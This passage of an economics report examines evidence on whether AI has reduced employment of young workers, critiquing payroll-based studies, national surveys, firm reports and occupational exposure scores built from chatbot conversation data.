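Employment of young workers declined because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Differences in base pay were small. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changed the results. By the same measure, the shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the effect,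 whatever it is, is not going away.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The firms in ADP's records are anonymous, so the researchers can't find out from another source which of them use AI. As a partial substitute, the researchers grouped states by how much their workforces use the chatbot Claude. Young employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and by less in those with the lightest. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states where many people use Claude probably differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

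### Surviving firms and other selection

Like ADP's clients in general, the sample over-represents large employers and manufacturers. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees. It also over-represents wholesale trade and workers in AI-exposed occupations, and under-represents retail, restaurants and hotels. The researchers count workers without reweighting, whereas ADP reweights its published employment report to match official totals.

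Requiring firms to appear in the payroll records every month adds survivor bias, because firms that last tend to grow faster than firms that fail. This bias has a large effect on estimates of total employment.

| Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| ADP clients present every month | +6.3% |
| ADP sample that lets firms enter and leave | −3.7% |
| All US nonfarm payrolls (BLS) | +3.1% |

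Survivor bias can distort total employment without distorting the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. If keeping only surviving firms raised measured employment by 3% in both kinds of job, the 0.89 and 1.10 would each be 3% too high, but their ratio would still imply a 19% shortfall. The ratio is wrong only if leaving out closed firms changes the two figures by different percentages. For example, if many of the closed firms were software start-ups with young programmers, data from the surviving firms would understate the decline in exposed jobs.

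Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger sample that included firms that joined or left ADP, and found a similar pattern. This suggests that survivor bias among ADP clients is not the main explanation, but those clients may still differ from other employers. Employment in the larger sample fell 3.7% while national employment grew, so the sample reflects clients joining and leaving ADP as well as hiring and firing.

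The excess of exposed occupations has a more limited effect. It would exaggerate any AI-related decline as a share of total youth employment, but it doesn't by itself distort a comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs. The excess of large firms does distort that comparison if large and small firms treat junior staff differently. The direction of the distortion is uncertain, since Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, using Danish registers, that the employment shortfall at AI adopters came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff.

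### The comparison with a national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, asks people about their jobs regardless of who employs them. The researchers used it to calculate the same gap nationally for 22- to 25-year-olds, which is the change in employment in the most exposed group of occupations minus the change in the least exposed group.

Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth in ADP's data was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group. In the national survey it was 2.2 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, changed the estimate to 1.9 points lower, so the kinds of workers covered explain almost none of the difference between the two sources.

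The two sources agree in some sectors and not in others.

| Sector | Share of young workers, national | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, national | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −0.213 | −0.231 |
| Goods production | 19.5% | 22.9% | +0.057 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −0.049 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +0.245 | −0.074 |
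| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −0.015 | −0.080 |

In professional, information and financial services, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs was nearly the same at ADP's clients as in the country as a whole, although the national figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.353 to −0.072. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did worse than less exposed ones at ADP's clients but much better nationally.

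ADP's sample has too many young workers in the first of these sectors and too few in the second, so reweighting by sector seems an obvious remedy. But it would achieve little. Averaging ADP's five gaps with ADP's own sector shares gives −0.126, and using the national shares instead gives −0.109. The national gaps, averaged with the national shares, come to +0.013. Correct sector shares therefore remove only about an eighth of the difference. (These averages don't quite match the overall gaps because exposed and less exposed workers are spread differently across sectors.)

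No other set of sector weights would make ADP's estimate match the national −0.022 either. ADP's sector gaps run from −0.231 to −0.037, and any weighted average of them must lie in that range. Giving hospitals and schools more weight makes ADP's −0.074 for that sector count for more, but the national figure for the same sector is +0.245. Finer cells would help only if ADP's clients included enough of the kinds of employer that produced the national result.

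The ADP data and the national survey differ mostly in the least exposed workers, who serve as the comparison group. Employment of young workers in this group, which includes janitors, laborers and home health aides, grew by 11% to 17% in every sector of the ADP sample but was flat nationally. The group's overall growth at ADP's clients must also lie in that range, so a gap of 13.2 points means that employment in the most exposed group changed by between -2% and 4%, compared with about -2% in the national survey. Young people in highly exposed jobs therefore did no worse at ADP's clients than elsewhere up to 2024, and the gap is larger in ADP's data because less exposed jobs grew so fast there.

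This makes the 19% figure less reliable as a national estimate, but it doesn't show that the ADP pattern is false. If ADP's surviving clients were simply growing faster than other employers, their exposed jobs should have grown faster too, but they barely did.

The Census Bureau revised the population totals behind the national survey's 2024 weights, mainly because it had improved its estimates of immigration. It advised users to compare percentages or averages across years instead of totals, but the study had to compare totals. The revision mostly affected people who are not the main householder, a group that includes 73% of young workers in the least exposed jobs and 62% in the most exposed. If the 2024 weights for these people were too low, employment in less exposed jobs would appear to fall.

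To see how much the official weights might matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared unweighted counts of respondents. The national gap widened from −0.022 to −0.047. For full-time employees it widened from −0.019 to −0.042, which removes about a fifth of the difference from ADP's figure. In education, health and public administration the gap shrank from +0.245 to +0.112, still far from ADP's figure. Unweighted counts are no better as a national estimate, since they also change when different people answer the survey, but they show that the official weights could explain part of the disagreement.

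The comparison stops in 2024. The gap in ADP's data had grown to about −0.205 by mid-2026, so most of the evidence for a widening gap comes from after the comparison ends.

### Workers who move outside the sample

Young workers who don't find jobs at ADP's clients may find them elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations, and firms in the payroll sample employ 600 of them.

| Employer | Exposed young workers, 2022 | Exposed young workers, 2026 |
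|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 600 | 540 |
| Other existing firms | 400 | 400 |
| New firms | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Employment in the sample fell 10%, although national employment hasn't changed. Multiplying both years by the same weight leaves the fall at 10%, as with the growth rates in ADP's employment report. If some sampled firms shrank less than others, weights can move the estimate toward those firms, but never beyond the change at the firm that did best. The 60 new jobs are at employers that the sample cannot represent.

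A random sample of all firms that existed in 2021 would have solved part of this problem, since it would have included firms that were gaining workers as well as those losing them. It would still have missed every firm founded later. To include those, researchers must keep adding new firms to the sample, as the Census Bureau does when it replaces the BTOS sample each year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat reallocation as a serious concern because Americans have been applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. But they also cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, and more senior ones, so these firms may not hire many junior workers.

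The national survey counts workers wherever they go, so it can be used as a rough test. If young analysts had left ADP's clients for other financial firms, the gap in professional, information and financial services should be much smaller nationally than at ADP's clients. The two gaps are almost the same, which is evidence against large movements within that sector, though the confidence interval is wide enough that some movement is possible. Movement between sectors is more plausible. In education, health and public administration, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs grew by about 13% nationally and 7% at ADP's clients. Some graduates who would once have joined a bank may now work for a hospital or a state agency, but only records that follow individuals could show this.

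### Near-complete records without occupations

Government payroll records avoid many of these sampling problems. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used Census Bureau statistics that link workers to nearly all employers, including new and small ones and those that use other payroll companies. The study divided the economy into cells, such as software publishing in Texas, and compared cells with high and low AI exposure. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries.

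As in the ADP study, the main cause was a fall in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate is hires divided by employment, and fewer young workers were employed. A cell that employs 1,000 people and hires 200 a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If it shrinks to 880 people and hires 176 a year, the rate is still 20%, though it is hiring 12% fewer people.

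Tucker's figures still include workers who left an ADP client for a start-up in the same industry and state, so such moves can't explain the 12%. But moves to a less exposed industry do lower the count, so the 12% doesn't measure jobs lost to the economy as a whole.

The main weakness of the records is that they don't list occupations. A receptionist at a software company counts as working in an exposed industry, while an accountant at a construction firm does not. Suppose exposed occupations make up 60% of young employment in exposed industries and 30% elsewhere, and employment in those occupations falls by 19% everywhere while other employment stays level. Young employment would then fall by 11.4% in the exposed industries and 5.7% in the others, a gap of about six percentage points. With these shares, Tucker's larger gap would require either a much steeper fall in exposed occupations or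 some other reason for exposed industries to employ fewer young people.

Tucker found the pattern in most sectors, and hiring of younger workers fell suddenly relative to older workers when ChatGPT appeared. Some tests also showed trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic. The study has far better coverage than the ADP data and supports the direction of the ADP result, but it can't confirm the 19% figure or show that AI is the cause.

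### Timing, education and other explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, challenged the AI explanation because of the timing of the decline. According to a Brookings review, they found that job postings did fall more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, which could have discouraged firms from hiring office workers.

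Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points even after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. This reply is only partly convincing because, as they acknowledge, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and reflects mainly goods-producing industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025.

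The pandemic also complicates the timing. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned exposed occupations roughly to their old relative position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterward. The end of the pandemic boom therefore can't explain the later decline, although a slower change that began before ChatGPT still could.

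Adjusting for education weakens the result the most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap from 18 to 9 points among firms present since 2018. In the main sample, which starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 to 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers respond that AI may affect jobs through education, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They can't determine this from the data, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. But they also find that exposed jobs declined relative to others among occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

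A further adjustment compares jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, such as losing a big customer. In the first version of the study, this method showed a decline of 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) in the most exposed group. With improved occupation codes, newer data and the same rules for including firms, the decline is 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed group, however, grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about the cause and how far the results apply to the wider economy.

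Estimates of AI's effect on jobs can depend heavily on the sample, as the debate over remote work shows. Using online professional profiles and job postings, the economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records, but found that AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work lost its importance. Brynjolfsson's team attributes the conflict to the different samples, although the two studies also define junior workers differently. Neither source is a probability sample, so it is hard to know which to trust.

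### What household surveys can detect

The Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month in about 60,000 households, is a probability sample and more up to date than the American Community Survey. But in a typical month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. A count of 35 people varies by about 1/√35, or 17%, through chance alone, so a real decline of 19% from one month to another could easily go unnoticed.

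*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed, uses 12-month averages and three broad exposure groups to reduce the noise. The employment share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This relative fall of about 5% is smaller than the one in the ADP data. It happened mainly because fewer people entered work from outside the labor force, which fits the ADP finding about hiring. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points even if every missing worker had become unemployed.

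Other researchers have looked at unemployment and found little sign of an effect from AI. An analysis by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 in the least exposed. Those figures cover workers of all ages, for whom the ADP study didn't find large losses either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a closer test because it looks at recent graduates. It found that their unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change that conclusion.

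Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, subtitled their March 2026 article on young adults' jobs "Start by using the right measures". The choice of measure matters because employment and unemployment can move separately. If a computer science graduate can't find programming work and takes a job in a café, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. If the graduate is unemployed instead, the survey records the last job held, perhaps a café job, so unemployment among programmers doesn't rise. Employment in exposed occupations can also fall because fewer young people want those jobs or because more of them stay in college. The unemployment results are evidence against a wave of jobless graduates, but they don't rule out a shift in which jobs young people get.

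### Firms' own reports of job changes

In the BTOS supplement of November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked employers directly how AI had affected their business's total employment over the past six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.6%, 2.8% and 94.6%.

These appear to be percentages of firms that use AI, as Tabarrok interprets them. In the earlier round, 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of all firms used AI, so if the percentages referred to all firms, practically every AI user would have had to report a change. If they refer only to AI users, AI reduced employment at about 2% of the 18% of firms that used it, or roughly 0.4% of all firms.

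Nearly equal shares of firms report increases and decreases, but the job changes may not cancel out. If two shops each hire one person because of AI and two banks each cut 500, the shares are equal but there are 998 fewer jobs. Tabarrok notes that weighting by employment gives essentially the same percentages, which makes such an extreme imbalance less likely. But the weights reflect the size of the firm, not the size of the cut, so a bank with 10,000 employees counts the same whether it eliminates ten jobs or 5,000.

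AI-using firms employ about 32% of the country's 131 million private-sector workers. If 2% of those workers are at firms reporting a decrease, these firms employ about 840,000 people. An average cut of 5% would mean about 42,000 lost jobs in six months, and an average cut of 30% would mean about 250,000. The survey doesn't show which is closer, and the number of jobs that AI added is uncertain for the same reason. To estimate the net effect, the Bureau would have to ask each firm how many jobs it had added or cut.

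The employers' answers are compatible with the ADP results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those groups is therefore at most about 1.1% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). For a firm with 100 employees, that means hiring about one fewer young person over three and a half years. A manager asked about the past six months would probably report no change, especially if the firm had hired someone older or in a different job instead.

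Job cuts may become more common as firms use AI more widely. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts after the researchers controlled for functions and investment. AI had taken over employees' tasks at roughly one in ten firms using it. Among those firms, the share saying it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

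## Estimating job exposure from chatbot conversations

Studies of payroll records depend on scores of each job's exposure to AI. Older scores rate what AI could do in principle, while newer ones draw on what people ask chatbots to do. The newer scores are more realistic, but they reflect only one product's users. If programmers prefer Claude and accountants prefer ChatGPT, a score based on Claude conversations will make programming look more exposed than accounting, regardless of what AI can do in either job.

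### From conversations to scores

The best-known data come from the Economic Index published by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Until recently, each release drew on about a week of conversations. The March 2026 release used those from February 5 to 12 (Anthropic 2026). Software assigns each conversation to the closest task description in O*NET, a US government database covering around 800 occupations. An occupation's conversation share is the number of conversations assigned to its tasks divided by the total number of conversations.

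Microsoft researchers used about 200,000 conversations from September 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot to score how applicable AI is to each occupation, on a scale from zero to one.

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined measures of potential and actual AI use in a coverage score. A task counts as covered if a language model could make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks that people do together with Claude get half. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the day on a task that Claude automates, 20% on one they do together, and the rest on tasks with little Claude use. The job is then 50% covered.

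Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no coverage. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change in unemployment among the most exposed workers since ChatGPT's release. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, but the drop was barely statistically significant.

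### What a conversation share measures

A large conversation share doesn't necessarily mean that many workers in an occupation use AI. Bick and colleagues point out that the number of conversations depends on three quantities, which amount to

conversations = workers doing the task × share using AI for it × conversations per user

Suppose 1,000 people write reports, 10% of them use a chatbot for it, and each user has five conversations. Another 100 people debug software, 50% of them use a chatbot for it, and each user has ten conversations. Each task produces 500 conversations, even though chatbot use is five times as common among the people debugging software.

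Matching conversations to tasks adds further errors, because the software has the text but usually not the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help analyzing data, the software may match the request to a data-analysis task that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.

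Their worker survey differs greatly from the chatbot data on which tasks people use AI for. Its task shares have correlations of only 0.10 to 0.34 with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Task rankings agree better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.57, because a few catch-all tasks cause most of the disagreement in shares. A single task accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each chatbot.

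### The representation ratio

Even if the software matched every conversation to the right occupation, the users of one chatbot would still differ from the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut measure this difference with a representation ratio, an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. In consumer Claude data, computer and mathematical occupations account for 32.3% of conversations and 3.4% of employment, a ratio of 9.5. Food preparation and serving occupations account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of 0.08. Computer and mathematical occupations therefore have about 120 times as many conversations per worker as food preparation and serving occupations.

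| Occupation group | Share of employment | Share of consumer conversations | Ratio | Share of enterprise conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

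The consumer data come from people using Claude directly, while the enterprise data come from customers' own software sending requests to Claude. This may be why office work has a larger share in the enterprise data and teaching a smaller one.

Other chatbots have a different mix of uses. According to National Review, economists at OpenAI and Harvard found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages are about programming. That figure includes personal messages and isn't directly comparable with Claude's 32.3%, but some of the gap probably reflects Claude's popularity among programmers.

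The mix also changes over time. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking based on consumer Claude conversations. A researcher who treats the exposure score as a fixed feature of each job can therefore get different results depending on which week's conversations the score is based on.

### Why more conversations do not remove the bias

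Yin and Ogut write the score of occupation *o* on platform *p* as

*Eₒₚ* = *ψₒₚ* × *Eₒ* + *ηₒₚ* + *uₒₚ*

Here *Eₒ* is true exposure, the share of the occupation's tasks that AI can do or assist with at comparable quality, and *ψₒₚ* is the representation ratio. The error *ηₒₚ* arises when the platform's users do different tasks from other people in their occupation, and *uₒₚ* is random noise. If two occupations both have a true exposure of 0.4 but ratios of 2 and 0.5, their scores are 0.8 and 0.2 before the other errors.

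Collecting more conversations reduces only random noise. With a million conversations, the standard error of the 32.3% share would be about 0.05 percentage points. But the share is 29 points above the group's share of employment, and another hundred million conversations from the same mix of users would not shrink that gap, just as more customers of the same kind would not change Ramp's rate.

Ordinary random error makes an estimated effect look smaller than it is, but the error in a platform's score can also make it look larger. In large samples, Yin and Ogut's model gives

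estimated effect = true effect × *λκ* / (*λ*²*κ* + 1)

In this formula, *λ* is how much the score rises on average when true exposure rises by one point, and *κ* is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance in the score that is unrelated to true exposure. If *κ* is 16 and the true effect is −1, the estimate is −0.94 when *λ* is 1, −0.49 when *λ* is 2, and −1.6 when *λ* is 0.5. A platform with too many users in exposed occupations has a high *λ*, so estimates based on its data should usually understate AI's effects.

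### Ten scores in one regression

Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten different exposure scores to see how much the source of the score matters. Five are Claude conversation shares, three are versions of the coverage score and two are versions of the Copilot score. The data are 13.1 million person-year records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. The regression estimates how employment in more exposed occupations changed after 2022 relative to less exposed ones, adjusting for occupation, state, year and workers' characteristics.

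The table shows seven of the ten results. Each is the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage score, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Coverage score, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Consumer Claude share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
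| Enterprise Claude share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

The published coverage score implies about 14 fewer people employed per 10,000 for each standard deviation increase in exposure. Among the scores that were not reweighted, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Including the two reweighted scores raises this ratio to 22.

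The choice of platform may not explain all of the 1.9. A statistical test narrowly failed to rule out that all ten scores have the same employment effect. The scores also cover different occupations, so changing the score changed which workers were in the sample, which ranged from 8.6 to 12.3 million records.

For some scores, the estimate depends more on whether the pandemic years are included than on the choice of platform. Even without reweighting, leaving out 2020 and 2021 reduces the estimate for the published coverage score almost to zero. Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment rose much less in exposed occupations during the pandemic, because less exposed workers more often had in-person jobs. As in the payroll data, the end of that advantage could look like an effect of AI. Even when the pandemic years are excluded, exposed occupations were already on a different path before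 2022 by six of the seven scores tested, which makes it hard to attribute later differences to AI.

Yin and Ogut also rebuilt the coverage score separately from consumer and enterprise data. The estimated effects were negative with consumer data (−0.076 to −0.098) and positive with enterprise data (+0.015 to +0.055). They attribute the difference to the two groups of users, since Anthropic used the same software to classify both sets of conversations.

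This result is also fragile. None of the enterprise estimates differs significantly from zero. Without the pandemic years, the consumer and enterprise estimates swap signs in the August and November 2025 samples, and both are positive in the February 2026 sample. When the researchers use conversation shares instead of the coverage score, both estimates are negative.

### Reweighting and its bounds

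Dividing a score by the representation ratio should remove the error due to *ψ*, much as post-stratification restores each group to its share of the population. The correction shrinks the coverage estimate by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the Copilot estimate by 42%. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller change for Copilot because its data are closer to the mix of jobs in the economy. But without 2020 and 2021, the correction makes the coverage estimate larger and shrinks the Copilot estimate by 78%.

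They also re-analyzed Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of coverage with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that the Bureau projects 0.6 percentage points less growth for every additional 10 points of coverage. That amounts to 0.70 points per standard deviation of coverage, and reweighting reduces it to 0.38.

Other measures of exposure produce very different results in the same comparison. A Copilot score one standard deviation higher is associated with 1.50 points less projected growth. When Yin and Ogut used the share of workers who report using AI at work, the relationship reversed, and occupations with higher AI use had 1.67 points more projected growth. All of these results concern a forecast, so they can't show whether AI has reduced employment.

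Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds. They conclude that the true effect on employment is a decline of 0.01 to 0.14 points, and the true relationship with projected growth is between −0.38 and −0.70 points. This conclusion holds only if the selection of tasks within occupations biases the estimates in the same direction as the selection of occupations.

That assumption could easily fail. Programmers may be overrepresented among Claude's users, for example, but may bring it mainly difficult bugs and do routine coding with other tools. Their overrepresentation would then overstate the exposure of programming, while their choice of tasks would understate it. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption without data on how a representative group of workers divides its time between tasks.

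The bounds also fit poorly with the error model. Because the researchers standardize every score, doubling all of a score's values doesn't change the estimate, which depends instead on how closely the score tracks true exposure. In the simplest version of the model, the estimate equals the true effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure times the correlation between the score and true exposure. A correlation can't exceed one, so the true effect must be at least as large as the larger estimate and can't lie between the two.

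For the true effect to lie between them, occupations with many Claude users would have to be losing jobs for reasons other than AI exposure. This is plausible, since higher interest rates may have hurt software companies in particular. But the error model assumes that Claude use is unrelated to other causes of job loss.

### When reweighting discards real differences

Reweighting works especially badly for scores that are simply conversation shares. Dividing an occupation's conversation share by its representation ratio gives

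conversation share / (conversation share / employment share) = employment share

The result contains no information about AI. Yin and Ogut recognize this, but their simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund has the same problem. Allocating the money by Claude conversations sends $3.87 billion to well-paid occupations with many graduates. The alternative allocates it by employment alone, so janitors get money in proportion to their numbers whether or not AI can do any of their work.

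Reweighting the coverage score can also give odd results. A task counts as covered once people use Claude for it often enough, and further conversations don't raise coverage directly, so the score isn't a share of conversations. If programmers have the same representation ratio as their occupation group, dividing their 75% coverage by 9.5 gives 8%, which is hard to believe for a job with such heavy AI use. Cooks have zero coverage, which stays zero when divided by their ratio, so if they use other chatbots to plan menus, reweighting can't recover that use.

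A low conversation share may also mean that few people in an occupation use AI at all. In 2024 survey data that Yin and Ogut tabulate, 55% of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work, compared with 10% of food preparation workers. This gap accounts for a factor of about six in the 120-fold difference in conversations per worker. The remaining factor of about 20 combines heavier use by each user, a preference for Claude, matching errors and changes since 2024.

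Only some of these differences are errors. A programmer who consults AI 30 times a day is probably more exposed than a cook who asks for one recipe a week. Across occupations, the correlation between the representation ratio and reported AI use is 0.25 to 0.39, depending on the platform. Yin and Ogut see this as evidence of selection, but it also means that the ratio contains information about real use, and dividing by the ratio removes that information. Anthropic similarly found more Claude use in states with more computer and mathematical workers.

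A better correction would compare Claude's users in each occupation with all AI users in that occupation, instead of with all workers. That would adjust for people's choice of chatbot while keeping differences across occupations in how common AI use is. Surveys could provide the number of AI users in each occupation, but only roughly. Bick and colleagues publish adoption rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the standard error can be about 11 percentage points.

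### What the companies know about their users

A survey of Claude users shows another problem with the representation ratio. Anthropic (2026) linked answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their Claude sessions from May and June. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for work that O*NET lists under other occupations, such as writing code or marketing copy.

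Managers hold 7% of American jobs. Their representation ratio is 0.6 when calculated from sessions but 3.3 when calculated from survey respondents. Reweighting by sessions would therefore raise the score for management to correct for a shortage of managers that may not exist. The survey has selection problems too, because users chose whether to answer and Anthropic excluded those with fewer than five sessions. The two methods agree for computer and mathematical occupations, which account for around 30% of both respondents and sessions.

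Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied to Yin and Ogut directly, but both acknowledge limits in their data. Anthropic describes its survey as "not representative of the general population" and says it can't conclusively identify the jobs of people making requests. It now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per release, which shows changes over time better but still misses people who use other chatbots or none. OpenAI warns that its published usage statistics leave out the content of enterprise messages and therefore "likely understate business use".

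If Anthropic published conversation counts by users' own occupations, researchers could calculate the ratio without guessing people's jobs from their requests. The data would still miss workers who have lost their jobs to AI. For instance, if a publisher replaces its translators with software, those translators stop asking Claude for help at work, so translation could look less exposed in consumer data even as AI eliminates translation jobs.

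## Keeping a running measure of AI use across the economy

Surveys that represent the whole economy are often slow or too small for detailed results, while company records are fast and detailed but cover customers who aren't typical of the economy. Statisticians can combine the two by taking the level of adoption from the latest survey and using company records to estimate the change since then. When the next survey arrives, they use it to correct the estimate, as ADP does with official employment counts, a process called benchmarking.

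### Three ways to carry a survey result forward

Suppose an analyst knows that about 18% of firms used AI in December 2025, according to BTOS, and wants to estimate the rate for September 2026 from Ramp's data. Ramp's rate rose from 46.6% to 55.9% over those months. The analyst could assume that the official rate changed in one of three ways:

- By the same ratio: 18 × 55.9/46.6 = 21.6%.
- By the same number of points: 18 + (55.9 − 46.6) = 27.3%.
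- By the same change in log-odds, which means multiplying the odds by the same factor. The odds are the share of adopters divided by the share of non-adopters. Ramp's odds rose from 0.873 to 1.268, a factor of 1.45. Multiplying the official odds of 0.22 by 1.45 gives 0.319, or a rate of 24.2%.

The BTOS estimate for the round ending October 4 was 24.6%, so the log-odds rule came closest. Using that rule means assuming that selection into Ramp's sample, the *k* of the earlier sensitivity analysis, stayed constant.

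However, this calculation mixes vintages, meaning versions of a series published at different times. Ramp published the 46.6% before it updated its methods in 2026, and it also revises its figures for recent months. For example, Ramp reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026, but later revised the figure to 43.5%.

Ramp's current vintage shows a 12.1-point rise over the year to September 2026, which puts its September 2025 rate at 43.8%. BTOS did not yet include its broader question in September 2025. Extending the series for that question back from its first result, 17.3% in November, at the old series' growth rate gives about 16.7% for September. The table compares this calculation with two that start from Ramp's originally published figures. Ramp's November figure comes from its *Business AI adoption flatlines*. The BTOS rates for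 November and December are averages of two rounds in Kent Applied's table.

| Starting month | Ramp | BTOS | Same ratio | Same points | Same log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, current vintage | 43.8% | about 16.7% | 21.3% | 28.8% | 24.6% |
| November 2025, as first published | 45.0% | 17.25% | 21.4% | 28.2% | 24.4% |
| December 2025, as first published | 46.6% | 17.75% | 21.3% | 27.1% | 23.9% |

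The two BTOS rounds covering most of September 2026 averaged 24.2%. The log-odds rule's predictions are within half a percentage point of that average in every row, but the rows are barely separate tests because all three end in the same month. If Ramp's new method had lowered the December figure by one point, that row's prediction would have risen by 0.7 points.

One success is weak evidence for the rule. The three rules gave estimates spread over about seven points, so one of them was likely to be close to the right answer, and we chose the best one after seeing that answer. Adoption also rose steadily in both sources during this period. The rule could fail if Ramp began signing up a different kind of customer, or if small firms suddenly caught up. A fairer test would fix the rule in advance and compare its predictions with the official rate for several sectors over several years.

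### Correcting the estimate when a survey arrives

If an analyst had used the same-points rule since December, their estimate would have been 2.9 points too high by September. Once the survey showed this, the analyst would restart from 24.2% and also revise the estimates for the months in between. If the error had built up evenly over the nine months, the June estimate would fall by six-ninths of 2.9 points, or 1.9 points.

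A full correction makes sense here because the average of two BTOS rounds has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. For a small sector with a standard error of three points, a full correction would replace a possible error in the prediction with noise from the survey. It would usually work better to average the prediction and the survey result, with more weight on whichever has been more accurate.

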